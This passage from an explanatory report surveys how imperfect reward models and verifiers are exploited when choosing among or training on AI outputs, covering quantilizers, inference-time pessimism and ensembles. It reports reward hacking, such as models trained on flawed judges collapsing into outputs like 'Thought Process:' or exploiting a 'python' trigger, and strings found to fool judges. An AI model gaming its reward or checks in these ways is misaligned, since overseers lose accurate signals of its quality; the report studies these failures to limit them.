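SPLIT uses these data to estimate how the generator's success rate varies between tasks and how often the selector accepts correct and wrong candidates. It also estimates how much errors overlap when the system uses several generators or asks for several verdicts. It then applies the success formula to each combination of generators, sample counts and checks within the budget, and picks the one with the highest predicted success.

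On tasks outside the pilot, the plans came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule Iyengar tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The rule "use the strongest model" lost about 12 points on MATH because small budgets didn't cover even one of its answers. Asking for nine judge verdicts instead of one didn't help on MATH-500 but added 4.8 points on GPQA with 64 candidates.

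SPLIT often chose well even when its forecasts were poor. In one setting on MATH, the largest forecasting error among the possible plans averaged 11.1 points, but the chosen plan was only 0.54 points below the best. Most of the error affected all the plans alike, so it didn't change their order.

For someone who needs the forecast itself, extending a simple curve fitted to the pilot results can work better than SPLIT. The curve's average error was 2.6 points for coverage, against 3.3 for SPLIT. When a bug-fixing system returned its highest-scoring candidate, the curve's error was 1.6 points and SPLIT's was 3.3, which is a real drawback to using SPLIT for best-of-n. SPLIT did better where false positives limited success. In a test with a simulated selector, its error was 1.9 points, against 7.6 for the curve.

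A pilot with no false positives can also make a selector look more reliable than it is. Even if the selector accepts none of 100 wrong drafts, its false positive rate could plausibly be 3%. If 20% of drafts are correct and the selector accepts 90% of those, a 3% false positive rate would mean that only 88% of accepted drafts are correct.

The pilot becomes outdated when the generator changes. On HumanEval, the same tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A company that upgrades its generator without repeating the pilot could badly underestimate the selector's errors.

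### When the overseer shares the error

All these tests need labels, and the labels usually come from the overseer. Suppose the head of support tends to prefer replies that promise an early payment date. The selector learned this preference from her, and she labels the pilot with the same preference. When the selector picks a reply with a false promise, she labels it a success. A larger pilot would only measure more precisely how well the selector agrees with her.

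The HumanEval figures show how much such a test can miss, because correctness was checked with a larger set of tests. If the original tests had been both the selector and the answer key, the measured false positive rate would have been zero for every model.

A test can predict a selector's results better when people label it instead of a model. *Cheems* (2025) compared benchmarks for Chinese reward models with best-of-32 results for 26 of the models. Human-labelled benchmarks predicted those results better than versions labelled by GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o graded two of the three downstream tasks. But a different grader can still be a poor one. *PRMB* (2026) checked its benchmark for counseling conversations against best-of-16 results graded by BERTScore. BERTScore is an automatic measure of textual similarity, so it can't establish whether a reply is appropriate for the client.

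The new evidence needs to have different errors from the selector's. A colleague who, like the selector, can't see the customer's file may believe the same false promise. Payment records would show whether the date was right, and a reviewer with the file and more time could check the rest of the reply. The company could also plant known mistakes in otherwise good drafts, although this tests only for the kinds of mistakes someone has thought of. Later events, such as the customer writing again about the same bonus, can reveal unexpected problems, but the company may miss some because not every customer writes again.

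Because such checks are expensive, the company should use them on the drafts the selector picks. It could run best-of-n with the number of drafts it plans to use, then have the reviewer compare each winner with a random draft for the same question, without knowing which is which. If the winners are no better, the selector isn't helping customers, even if it agrees closely with the head of support.

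## Which selection rules limit the damage from a selector's errors?

Suppose a pilot shows that the selector chooses well among a few drafts but badly among a hundred. The company could generate only about as many drafts as gave the best results in the pilot, or it could keep generating a hundred and change the selection rule. The simplest change is to pick at random among the k highest-scoring drafts instead of always sending the top one.

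Picking at random from the top-ranked drafts can help with the selector that ranks replies by length alone. Its top choice among 100 drafts has an average true score of only 0.9, because quality falls with length among the longest 10% of replies. A random pick from the 30 longest averages 6.8, since only about a third of them are in that range. Best-of-n never gets above 6.2, whatever the number of drafts.

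### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked out the theory of this rule in a 2016 workshop paper. She was concerned about powerful agents whose goals leave something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks the possible actions by how well they serve the goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q. That fraction is measured over a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is.

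In a generate-and-rerank system, the generator supplies the base distribution. Picking at random among the selector's top k of N drafts approximates a quantilizer with q = k/N (*Explained simply quantilizers*).

The rule limits any harm that the proxy score overlooks. Suppose each draft has a hidden harm of zero or more. The expected harm of the draft the company sends is the total harm in the top k drafts, divided by k. Those k drafts can't contain more harm than all N together, and N drafts contain on average N times the harm of one. Therefore

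expected harm after selection ≤ (N/k) × expected harm of one random draft

The factor N/k is 1/q. Picking from the top 10% makes the expected harm at most ten times as large, and picking from the top 1% at most a hundred times. For best-of-1,000, the factor is 1,000. The proof assumes nothing about the selector, so the bound holds even for one that ranks the most harmful drafts first.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee reaches a higher expected proxy score. Carey (2019) explains why in *When to use quantilization*. All the harm might lie in a single reply, and a rule that made this reply more than 1/q times as likely as the generator does would break the guarantee. The rule therefore can't raise any reply's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, and the expected proxy score is highest when the top replies get the full increase and the others are never chosen.

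A smaller q raises the proxy score but also the possible harm. Suppose proxy scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a random draft's hidden harm averages 0.1 points.

| Share of drafts eligible (q) | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average proxy score | 0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Largest possible expected harm | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 10 |
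| Guaranteed result | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −7.3 |

The best guarantee comes from picking among roughly the top fifth. If the harm averaged more than 0.1, the best share would be larger.

The main objection is that the bound is only relative to the generator, so a risky generator stays risky. Suppose 5% of drafts promise a false payment date and the selector scores those drafts highest. Half of the top 10% then make that false promise, which is the full tenfold increase the bound allows. If the generator made such a promise in only one draft out of 1,000, the same rule would send one at most 1% of the time, whereas best-of-1,000 would do so 63% of the time.

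The guarantee also assumes that the effects missing from the proxy score are all harmful. Carey considers the case where they can be good or bad without limit. Large hidden benefits and harms may then cancel out in the generator's ordinary outputs, but selection could keep the harms and lose the benefits, so only a random draft is safe to send. But if no single reply can do more than a small amount of harm, taking the top-scoring draft may be the better choice.

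Repeated decisions are another weak point, according to MIRI. If an assistant picks from the top half of its drafts for each of ten messages in a conversation, any one message becomes at most twice as likely, but a particular sequence of ten can become 1,024 times as likely. The limit on each message therefore gives little protection against harm that comes from the messages in combination.

### Why best-of-n degrades, and a rule that doesn't

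Taylor's bound covers harm but not how good the chosen reply can be. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how close any selection rule can come to an ideal one when the selector is imperfect. Their answer depends on the selector's error, ε², and the coverage coefficient, C. ε² is the average squared difference between proxy and true scores over the generator's ordinary outputs. C, which differs from the coverage defined at the start of this report, measures how much more likely the ideal rule is to return its replies than the generator is to write them. If the ideal rule always returned one particular reply, and the generator wrote that reply 1% of the time, C would be 100.

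They proved that every selection rule has cases where its true score falls short of the ideal by at least

¼ × √C × ε

On a scale from 0 to 1, with C = 100 and ε = 0.02, the shortfall is 0.05. More computation can't remove it; only a better selector or a generator that writes good replies more often can.

Best-of-n may do much worse. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues bound its shortfall by

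C/n + √n × ε

The first term falls with n because a larger set of drafts is more likely to include a good one. The second grows with n because ε is an average over ordinary drafts, so a rare but severe error may barely raise it. Suppose the selector overrates one draft in 10,000 by a full point and scores all the others exactly. Its ε is only 0.01. Best-of-100 includes an overrated draft 1% of the time, but best-of-10,000 includes one 63% of the time, and the selector then picks it if no other draft scores as high.

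A well-chosen n balances the two terms, but in the worst cases best-of-n's shortfall still shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), where ε is the selector's error, while the best possible rule's shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε. If the selector's error falls by a factor of 1,000, best-of-n's shortfall falls by a factor of 100. The problem is that n sets both how many drafts the system looks at and how heavily the result depends on the selector's highest scores.

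Huang and colleagues separate the two jobs in a rule called inference-time pessimism. It has a second setting, β, which controls how cautious the selection is:

1. Draw n drafts and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the drafts is exactly 1. This quantity is the draft's weight.
3. Draw drafts one at a time and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight that any score could have.
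4. Return the first accepted draft. If the system accepts none of n drafts, return one more random draft.

To see what the weights do, suppose the generator writes only the five drafts about the referral bonus, each equally often, and β = 2. The cutoff is then 4.0.

| Draft | True score | Proxy score | Weight | Probability of being sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A promise of payment tomorrow | 1 | 8.1 | 2.05 | 41% |
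| The thirty-day rule | 9 | 6.8 | 1.40 | 28% |
| "In due course" | 4 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 19% |
| The rule for a different offer | 2 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 12% |
| A handover to a human colleague | 6 | 4.0 | 0 | 0% |

The expected true score is 3.9, compared with 1 for the top-scoring draft. A random pick would still be better, at 4.4, because the selector's scores for these drafts are slightly negatively correlated with their quality. With β = 0.2, the rule always sends the top-scoring draft, as best-of-n does. With β = 20, it picks almost at random.

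The cap on the weights limits the damage from the selector's errors. No score can exceed 10 on this scale, so no reply can become more than (10 − 4)/2 = 3 times as likely as it is under the generator, however many drafts the system draws. A penalty on the KL divergence leads to weights that grow exponentially with the score, which have a much higher cap. If β is a tenth of the score range, straight-line weights let a reply become roughly 10 times as likely, while exponential weights can let it become more than 20,000 times as likely.

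For a fixed β, Huang and colleagues' guarantee holds for every sufficiently large n. With the right β, the rule's shortfall is within a constant factor of the best possible. But choosing that β requires knowing C and ε, which a developer can only estimate.

In the experiments, four reward models chose among 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. These are the results for school mathematics (GSM8K) and for mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test:

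| Reward model | Best-of-n, GSM8K | Pessimism, GSM8K | Best-of-n, MMLU | Pessimism, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% | −5.6% | −0.7% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% | +7.6% | +14.3% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% | +25.4% | +24.5% |
| Armo-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +16.2% | +21.1% |

The percentages are gains in accuracy over a single answer. Pessimism removed most of the damage from the weakest selector and reduced accuracy very little with better ones. But many of the differences were within the margin of error, and the comparison favors pessimism because the researchers used the best β they found but kept n at 8,192 for both methods. A developer who also tuned n would probably see a smaller difference.

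### How far a selector can mislead

Unspecified constants make it hard to turn these formulas into a number of drafts. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, proved a related bound without such constants. Let a draft's weight w be N times its probability of being chosen, so that every draft has weight 1 under random choice. The distance that a rule moves from random choice is

s = √(average of (w − 1)² over the N drafts)

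If the system picks at random among the top k of N drafts, each of those k drafts has weight N/k and the rest have weight 0, so the standard deviation of the weights is s = √(N/k − 1). If the selector's error has standard deviation σ over the same N drafts, the true gain from selection differs from the apparent gain, measured in proxy scores, by at most σ × s.

The apparent gain minus the true gain equals the average of (w − 1)(e − ē), where e is the selector's error on a draft and ē is the average error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most sσ, where s and σ are the root-mean-square values of w − 1 and e − ē.

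Suppose there are 256 drafts, the proxy scores have a standard normal distribution, and σ = 0.3.

| Pick at random among the top | 256 | 32 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent gain | 0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Largest possible error, σ × s | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Guaranteed gain | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.0 |

Picking among the top 16 guarantees a gain of about 0.8 points, while taking the single best draft could leave the company 2 points worse off than a random pick. That loss is a worst case, which would require the selector to overrate the winning draft by 4.8 points and score the other 255 almost perfectly. Still, no smaller bound holds if the developer knows only σ about the error.

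Bakshi and Bose also found the rule with the best guarantee. It uses the same kind of straight-line weights as inference-time pessimism, with the slope 1/λ chosen so that λ × s = σ. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the proxy scores, no rule can guarantee a gain, and the safest choice is not to select.

### Robots that exploit their selectors

Bakshi and Bose tested these ideas on simulated robots. A controller trained to imitate recorded behavior proposes a plan, and the planner makes 256 noisy copies of it. A selector trained on pairwise comparisons scores the copies. The planner combines them into an average weighted toward the high-scoring ones, executes the first action, and repeats the process at the next step. The weights are fairly even in a gentle search, but in a hard search nearly all the weight goes to the top-scoring plan, much as in best-of-n.

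The planner could predict the exact result of every plan, so only the selector's judgment of those results could be wrong. The table shows true returns, where higher is better. The drawer and plate tasks involve a robot arm, and "human" means 300 comparisons between pairs of clips by one of the researchers, who didn't know the clips' true returns.

| Method | Half-cheetah (running) | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, human | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
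|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating controller, no selection | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Perfect selector, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Learned selector, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned selector, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Learned selectors, cautious rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

Hard search with a learned selector did worse than the imitating controller on all of these tasks. The largest drop was 76%, from 898 to 216, with the human labels. Hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs, while the imitating controller opened it every time. On the hopper, even a perfect selector did worse because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead, so selector errors don't explain all of the loss there.

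Accuracy on held-out labels did not predict these failures. It ranged from 75% to 97%, and the selector behind the 76% fall was the one with 97%. The person who labelled its training data had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose also ordered those pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. The planner has to choose among plans that differ only slightly, and the original labels contained no information about such differences. Another drawer selector had 88% accuracy on held-out pairs, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's own proposals.

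Plain best-of-n failed in the same way. With a selector trained on 500 comparisons, choosing among 16 or more noisy actions did worse than executing one noisy action. The return fell from 755 to 530 on the drawer and from 878 to 375 on the plate. With 2,000 comparisons, best-of-n beat a single noisy action at every n tested. But the extra comparisons didn't make every planner safe. Hard search with the weighted average worked on the drawer but still failed badly on the plate.

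The cautious rule in the table needs an estimate of σ, which Bakshi and Bose get from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If the selector orders a share c of those pairs correctly, and the scores follow a joint normal distribution, its correlation with the truth is

ρ = sin(π(c − ½))

and σ is √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the scores. At c = 90%, that comes to about 0.3 standard deviations, the value in the example with 256 drafts. At 75% it is 0.7, and at 50% or below the rule doesn't select at all.

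On the drawer and plate tasks with synthetic labels, the robot using the rule earned 86–94% of the imitating controller's return and succeeded in every run. The rule limited the damage, but the robot would have done better without a selector. With the human labels, the rule correctly prevented a search. It improved on the imitating controller only on the hopper.

These results also depend on ranking the 100 pairs by their true returns, which a real developer would not have. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked the pairs instead, the rule relied too heavily on the selector, and only 5 of 10 runs opened the drawer. With another person's rankings, all 10 did. An overseer who shares the selector's mistakes can't detect them, which is also a problem when testing selectors.

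Better labels helped more than any of the rules. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels for comparisons of the planner's own behavior, which raised hard search's score on the drawer from 504 to 834. Adding a penalty for disagreement among five selectors raised it to 975, above the imitating controller's score.

### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

All the rules so far treat every departure from the generator's usual output alike. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that this is too conservative, since an unusual reply may be excellent. They prefer to lower the scores of individual replies where the selector is likely to be wrong.

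To find atypical answers, one method trains a small network to predict the selector's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network learns from the generator's own answers to practice questions and needs no labels. Its prediction error is small for answers that resemble the practice ones and large for others. The system subtracts a multiple of that error from each answer's proxy score and returns the answer with the highest adjusted score. Charniak and Johnson's reranker stayed close to the generator more simply, by using the generator's log-probability as a feature.

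Yu and colleagues used the 1.4-billion-parameter OASST reward model to choose among answers from a small Llama model. The penalty network was trained only on GSM8K questions.

| Test | Selector alone, at its best n | Selector alone, n = 512 | Selector with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
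| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and some of it on the other two tests. But on those two, ignoring the selector and returning the most familiar answer worked better than combining familiarity with the selector's score. The selector was contributing little or doing harm there, so the results are weaker evidence for cautious selection than they first appear.

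The network's prediction target matters. When Yu and colleagues trained the network to predict the output of a randomly weighted one instead of the selector's own representation, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never rose above 74.9%. The selector's representation reflects the features its scores depend on, while a random network responds to any unusual feature.

### Requiring answers to be frequent

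When problems have short final answers, a system can check familiarity more directly by counting how often each answer appears. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) groups the candidates by final answer and discards every answer whose share of the candidates is below a threshold α. It then returns the remaining answer with the highest average proxy score.

The threshold limits the selector's error because an answer that makes up a share α of the generator's output contributes at least α × error² to the average squared error, ε². The error on that answer is therefore at most ε/√α, a limit that doesn't hold for rarer answers. With ε = 0.02 and α = 1%, the error can't exceed 0.2, no matter how many candidates the system draws.

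Di and colleagues tested Best-of-Majority on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with between 100 and 2,000 answers per problem. Best-of-n tended to get worse as the number of answers grew, and a majority vote did poorly throughout. Best-of-Majority did better than both from 200 answers on and declined little. Unlike a majority vote, it can select a correct answer that isn't the most common one, as long as that answer passes the threshold.

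Drafted replies to customers almost never match word for word, so the company would have to decide what counts as the same answer. For example, it could group drafts by the payment date they give, which would filter out a date that appears in only one draft. But if the generator often promises payment tomorrow, that promise would pass the filter.

### Combining several selectors

A draft that one selector overrates may not get a high score from another. One selection rule therefore averages the scores of several selectors trained on the same labels and subtracts a penalty when they disagree. Bakshi and Bose used five selectors and subtracted one standard deviation from the average, a method they credit to Thomas Coste and colleagues (2024). In hard search, this raised the drawer result from 504 to 801 with synthetic labels. With the human labels, it raised the drawer result only from 216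 to 261 and lowered the plate result from 436 to 406.

Bakshi and Bose suggest that disagreement reveals errors in situations unlike the training data, where the selectors extrapolate differently. It can't reveal a mistake that all five learned from their shared labels. In their tests, the disagreement understated the true spread of the errors by a factor of up to 2.8. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) similarly concluded that, for language models, ensembles of reward models reduce the exploitation of errors but don't eliminate it.

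For judges that accept or reject, the usual combination is a majority vote. Like a majority of an overseer's repeated labels, it strengthens whatever most of the verdicts favor, including a mistake. Iyengar derived the exact condition under which this backfires. Let T₁ and F₁ be the rates at which one judge accepts correct and wrong answers, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates for a majority of k. With many candidates, the vote lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct exactly when

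Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

Accepting more wrong answers is not enough to make the vote worse, because it may accept more correct ones too.

On MATH-500, a majority vote of nine judges accepted 5% more wrong answers than a single judge did, and 3% more correct ones. Precision fell on 61% of the problems, though average precision barely changed. On GPQA's science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones, and precision rose on 86% of the questions. So a company needs to measure the acceptance rates for both wrong and correct answers before it pays for more judges. In Iyengar's tests, each verdict used as much of the budget as generating another answer. A fixed policy of nine verdicts scored 1.7 points below the best plan on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA, even though voting helped there.

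### What caution costs when the selector is good

Suppose again that 256 drafts have standard normal proxy scores and σ = 0.3, but the selector's error is independent noise instead of the worst case. The top draft has a true gain of about 2.6, and a random pick from the top 16 gains about 1.8, so the safer rule gives up almost a third of the benefit. A quantilizer with a fixed q also stops improving as the number of drafts grows. With a perfect selector, picking at random from the top 10% gains about 1.8 whether there are 100 drafts or 10,000, while best-of-n rises from 2.5 to 3.9.

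A frequency threshold can do more harm on hard problems. If the correct answer makes up 0.3% of the generator's output, 2,000 attempts will contain about six copies of it, and a perfect selector would almost certainly find one. Best-of-Majority with a threshold of 0.5% requires ten copies, so it would usually discard the correct answer. Drawing thousands of candidates is most useful on such problems. A penalty for unfamiliar outputs does similar harm when the best reply is unlike what the generator usually writes, although a high enough proxy score can outweigh the penalty.

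How much return the cautious rule gave up depended on the robot's task. In the window-opening task, hard search with learned selectors raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, and the cautious rule lost part of that gain. Bakshi and Bose also compared the rules at 2,042 individual decision points. Given the true σ, the cautious rule never chose worse than random weighting, and its average gains were between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations. Hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings but lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations at its worst point. A robot makes 150 or 200 decisions in a row, and one bad decision can ruin the rest. A company that sends separate replies might accept an occasional bad one for a better average, unless a single false promise is very costly.

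## Is it more reliable to select among outputs than to train the generator on the selector's scores?

The selection rules in the last section leave the generator unchanged. The company could instead train the generator by reinforcement learning on practice questions, using the selector's scores as rewards. After training, the company sends the generator's first reply without running the selector for each customer.

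### The case for each

Keeping the generator fixed limits how much the selector's mistakes can affect the replies. If one draft in 10,000 contains a phrase that the selector scores far too highly, choosing the best of 16 drafts makes the phrase at most 16 times as common, so it appears in at most 0.16% of replies. Training has no such limit, because each time the generator writes the phrase, the high score makes it more likely to write it again, and the phrase may end up in every reply.

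Selecting among outputs also has practical advantages. The company can replace a faulty selector the same day it finds the fault, while a generator trained on the old scores keeps the behavior it learned until someone retrains it. Reviewers can read the drafts the selector rejected. The selector also stays more useful as a check, because a generator trained on its scores writes replies that nearly all score well, so the scores distinguish less clearly between good and bad ones.

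Training takes less computation than selection in the long run. Best-of-32 generates 32 answers to every question the system receives. A short training run might use 20,480 answers, as many as best-of-32 generates for 640 questions, plus the computation for updating the weights. After training, the system generates only one answer per question.

Training can also reach outputs that sampling would almost never find. If the generator writes an excellent reply once in a million attempts, best-of-100 won't help, but training can get there in stages, since each improvement makes the next one more likely. Training needs some initial success, however. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics with a method that compares eight answers to each question. Without worked examples in the prompt, only 0.08% of the model's answers were correct.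 At that rate, all eight answers would be wrong for 99.4% of questions, leaving training nothing to reinforce. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the starting accuracy to 18.3%, and training then worked.

### One verifier, used both ways

Hou's main experiment directly compared selecting among outputs with training the generator on the verifier's scores. The generator was OLMo-2-0425-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and the questions came from GSM8K. The verifier compared each final answer with the answer key. Hou then degraded it either by flipping each verdict with a fixed probability or by having it check only that the answer was in the required format.

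For selection, the untrained model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 questions and the verifier picked one. For training, the same verifier supplied the reward for 80 steps of 256 answers each. Hou tested the trained models on 1,319 other questions, using the exact verifier to score one answer per question. Most training conditions had two runs with different random seeds.

| Verifier | Accuracy with selection | Share of possible gain kept | Accuracy after training | Share of possible gain kept |
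|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | – | 18.3% | – |
| Exact | 77.2% | 100% | 44.4% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 57% | 42.1% and 45.9% | 91% and 106% |
| Format only | 21.3% | about 1% | 26.0% and 22.5% | 30% and 16% |

With 10% of verdicts flipped, selection lost almost half of its possible gain, while training had no measurable loss. With 30% flipped, selection kept only 14% of its possible gain. A technical failure prevented the final test of training at 30%, but after 60 steps the two training runs had kept 61% and 83% of the gain on a separate set of questions.

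These are shares of very different totals. Selection with the 10%-flip verifier added 32 percentage points, while training with the exact verifier added 26. The question sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but the experiment shows only that training was less sensitive to the noise, not that it gave better answers. The verifier used for selection also had access to the answer key for every question, an advantage few real systems have.

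### Averaging and picking a winner

Selection suffers because a single wrong verdict can decide the answer. Suppose only one of the 32 answers to a question is correct. The 10%-flip verifier accepts it 90% of the time, but also accepts about three of the 31 wrong ones. With no basis for choosing among the accepted answers, the system returns the correct one about 27% of the time, compared with 100% for an exact verifier.

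In training, each verdict only nudges the weights. If the verifier flips a share ε of its verdicts, the average reward is

average reward = (1 − 2ε) × correctness + ε

where correctness is 1 or 0. At ε = 0.1, correct answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1. Some wrong answers get rewarded by accident, but they are different ones each time, so over 20,480 verdicts their effects mostly cancel. What remains is a somewhat weaker push in the right direction.

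The training method does not exactly cancel this weakening, although Hou argues that it does. It subtracts the average reward of the eight answers and divides by their standard deviation, which would cancel the weakening if every reward shrank by the same factor. But individual flips also change the spread of the rewards. For a question that the model gets right 20% of the time, the normalized difference between correct and wrong answers falls to about 73% of its noise-free value in a large group. The optimizer can make up for part of the loss because it rescales each update.

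Repetition matters as well as averaging. Suppose that 20% of the generator's drafts are correct at the start, and that in each round it learns to reproduce exactly the mix of replies the selector accepts. Both selectors in the table accept 90% of correct drafts. One also accepts a random 10% of wrong drafts. The only wrong draft the other accepts is the promise of payment tomorrow, which makes up 1% of the initial drafts and which it always accepts.

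| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct replies, random errors | 20% | 69% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct replies, one wrong reply always accepted | 20% | 95% | 94% | 94% | 87% | 9% |

The first round of training gives the same result as selecting once from a very long list. When the selector's errors are random, selection can reach at most 69% correct replies, but training exceeds that because each further round multiplies the odds of a correct reply by nine again. When the error is consistent, selection works very well but prolonged training fails badly. The second selector accepts the promise slightly more often than the correct replies, so the promise gains on them in every round. This makes it far more dangerous to train on than the first, even though it accepts only 1.25% of wrong drafts.

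*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a general condition for training with a verifier that makes random errors. Training moves towards correct answers as long as the verifier is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, and noise mainly affects the speed. If the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer, wrong answers come to dominate the model's outputs. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced the boundary between these two outcomes. Even when a verifier meets this condition, there is still a limit to what selecting among outputs with it can achieve.

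### How far does Hou's result reach?

The experiment used one small model on easy mathematics, with a single run for the exact verifier. The two runs with 10% flips differ by almost four points, so a real loss of a few points could go unnoticed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and cites one on programming in which flipping 10% of individual verdicts led to a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points.

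Part of the gain from training may also have had little to do with the verifier. Hou measured the gain on answers sampled at random according to the model's probabilities. On the separate set of questions, the untrained model scored 21% that way but 42% when it always chose the most probable next word. With the second method, 80 steps of training on the exact verifier raised accuracy only to 53%. Training may therefore have helped largely by making the model's choices less random, which doesn't require an accurate verifier. This could also explain why training on format alone improved accuracy.

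Other models respond differently to noisy rewards. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. Results for Qwen models need particular caution, because training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the same test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Researchers still disagree about why, but one explanation is that many of the test problems were in the model's training data.

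The most important limit is that Hou's flips were random, so the generator could not learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues with a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Training on it lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, as expected if correct answers scored higher. Real judges have similar weaknesses. One judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning, and after a model was trained on it, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

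A false positive doesn't always lead to collapse. In one programming study, faulty unit tests raised the reward during training by about eight points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. But a developer can't distinguish such a case from collapse by watching the reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that the observations available during such training are generally not enough to detect the errors a verifier accepts. They propose auditing some of the answers for correctness and using the results to correct the training.

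### Moving further for the same gain

Hou's verifier gave yes-or-no verdicts. Gao and colleagues compared the two uses with reward models. With reinforcement learning, as with best-of-n, the true score rose and then fell, but the curve had a different shape. With d again the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, the gain in true score fits

R = d × (α − β log d)

This formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. For best-of-n, the corresponding factor is 4. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula probably fails very close to the original generator.

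Training needed a much larger divergence from the original generator than best-of-n did, both to improve the output and to make it worse. This doesn't mean that training optimized harder, because it can also change the generator in ways that don't affect the score, such as making it prefer one greeting over another, and every such change adds to the divergence. Best-of-n changes probabilities only according to the score. A divergence limit that works for one method therefore can't be used to set the limit for the other.

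The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. At first, training needed a larger rise in the proxy score to achieve the same real improvement, but it peaked at a higher true score than best-of-n did. With a selector of this kind, stopping training at the right moment could therefore work better than choosing the best n. Finding that moment requires true scores from outside the selector. Penalizing divergence during training didn't improve the trade-off and had about the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers suspected that this result depended on their settings.

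Later work has found that a selector's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor predictor of how well it works as a training reward. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, one verifier was far more accurate than a rule-based checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A checklist-based judge scored lower than specialized reward models on a benchmark but trained better generators. One reason may be that the generator changes during training. A verifier without access to reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones. That test didn't involve training, but the rejection rate could fall in the same way as a generator improves.

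Repairing the selector during training helps for a while. In one study, researchers searched for short strings that fooled a judge and retrained the judge to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses they had seen, but a new search found other strings that fooled the repaired judge 9–31% of the time.

### Training the generator on selected outputs

The two uses can also be combined. A year after Charniak and Johnson's reranking parser appeared, McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006), in *Effective Self-Training for Parsing*, ran the parser on unannotated newspaper sentences and added the resulting trees to its training data. Earlier attempts at self-training had mostly failed, because a parser that learns from its own output also learns its own mistakes.

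When the researchers added the generator's own first-choice trees to its training data, its f-score on development data fell from 90.3 to about 90.0, but adding the reranker's choices instead raised it to 91.0. More than half of that improvement came from the first 50,000 sentences. The reranker used evidence that the generator lacked, and training on its choices passed some of this evidence on to the generator.

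| F-score on the test sentences | Generator alone | With reranker | Gain from reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 89.7 | 91.3 | 1.6 |
| After self-training | 91.0 | 92.1 | 1.1 |

After self-training, the generator alone did as well as the reranking parser of 2005. The reranker still helped, but less than before. Retraining the reranker on the new sentences did not significantly improve the results.

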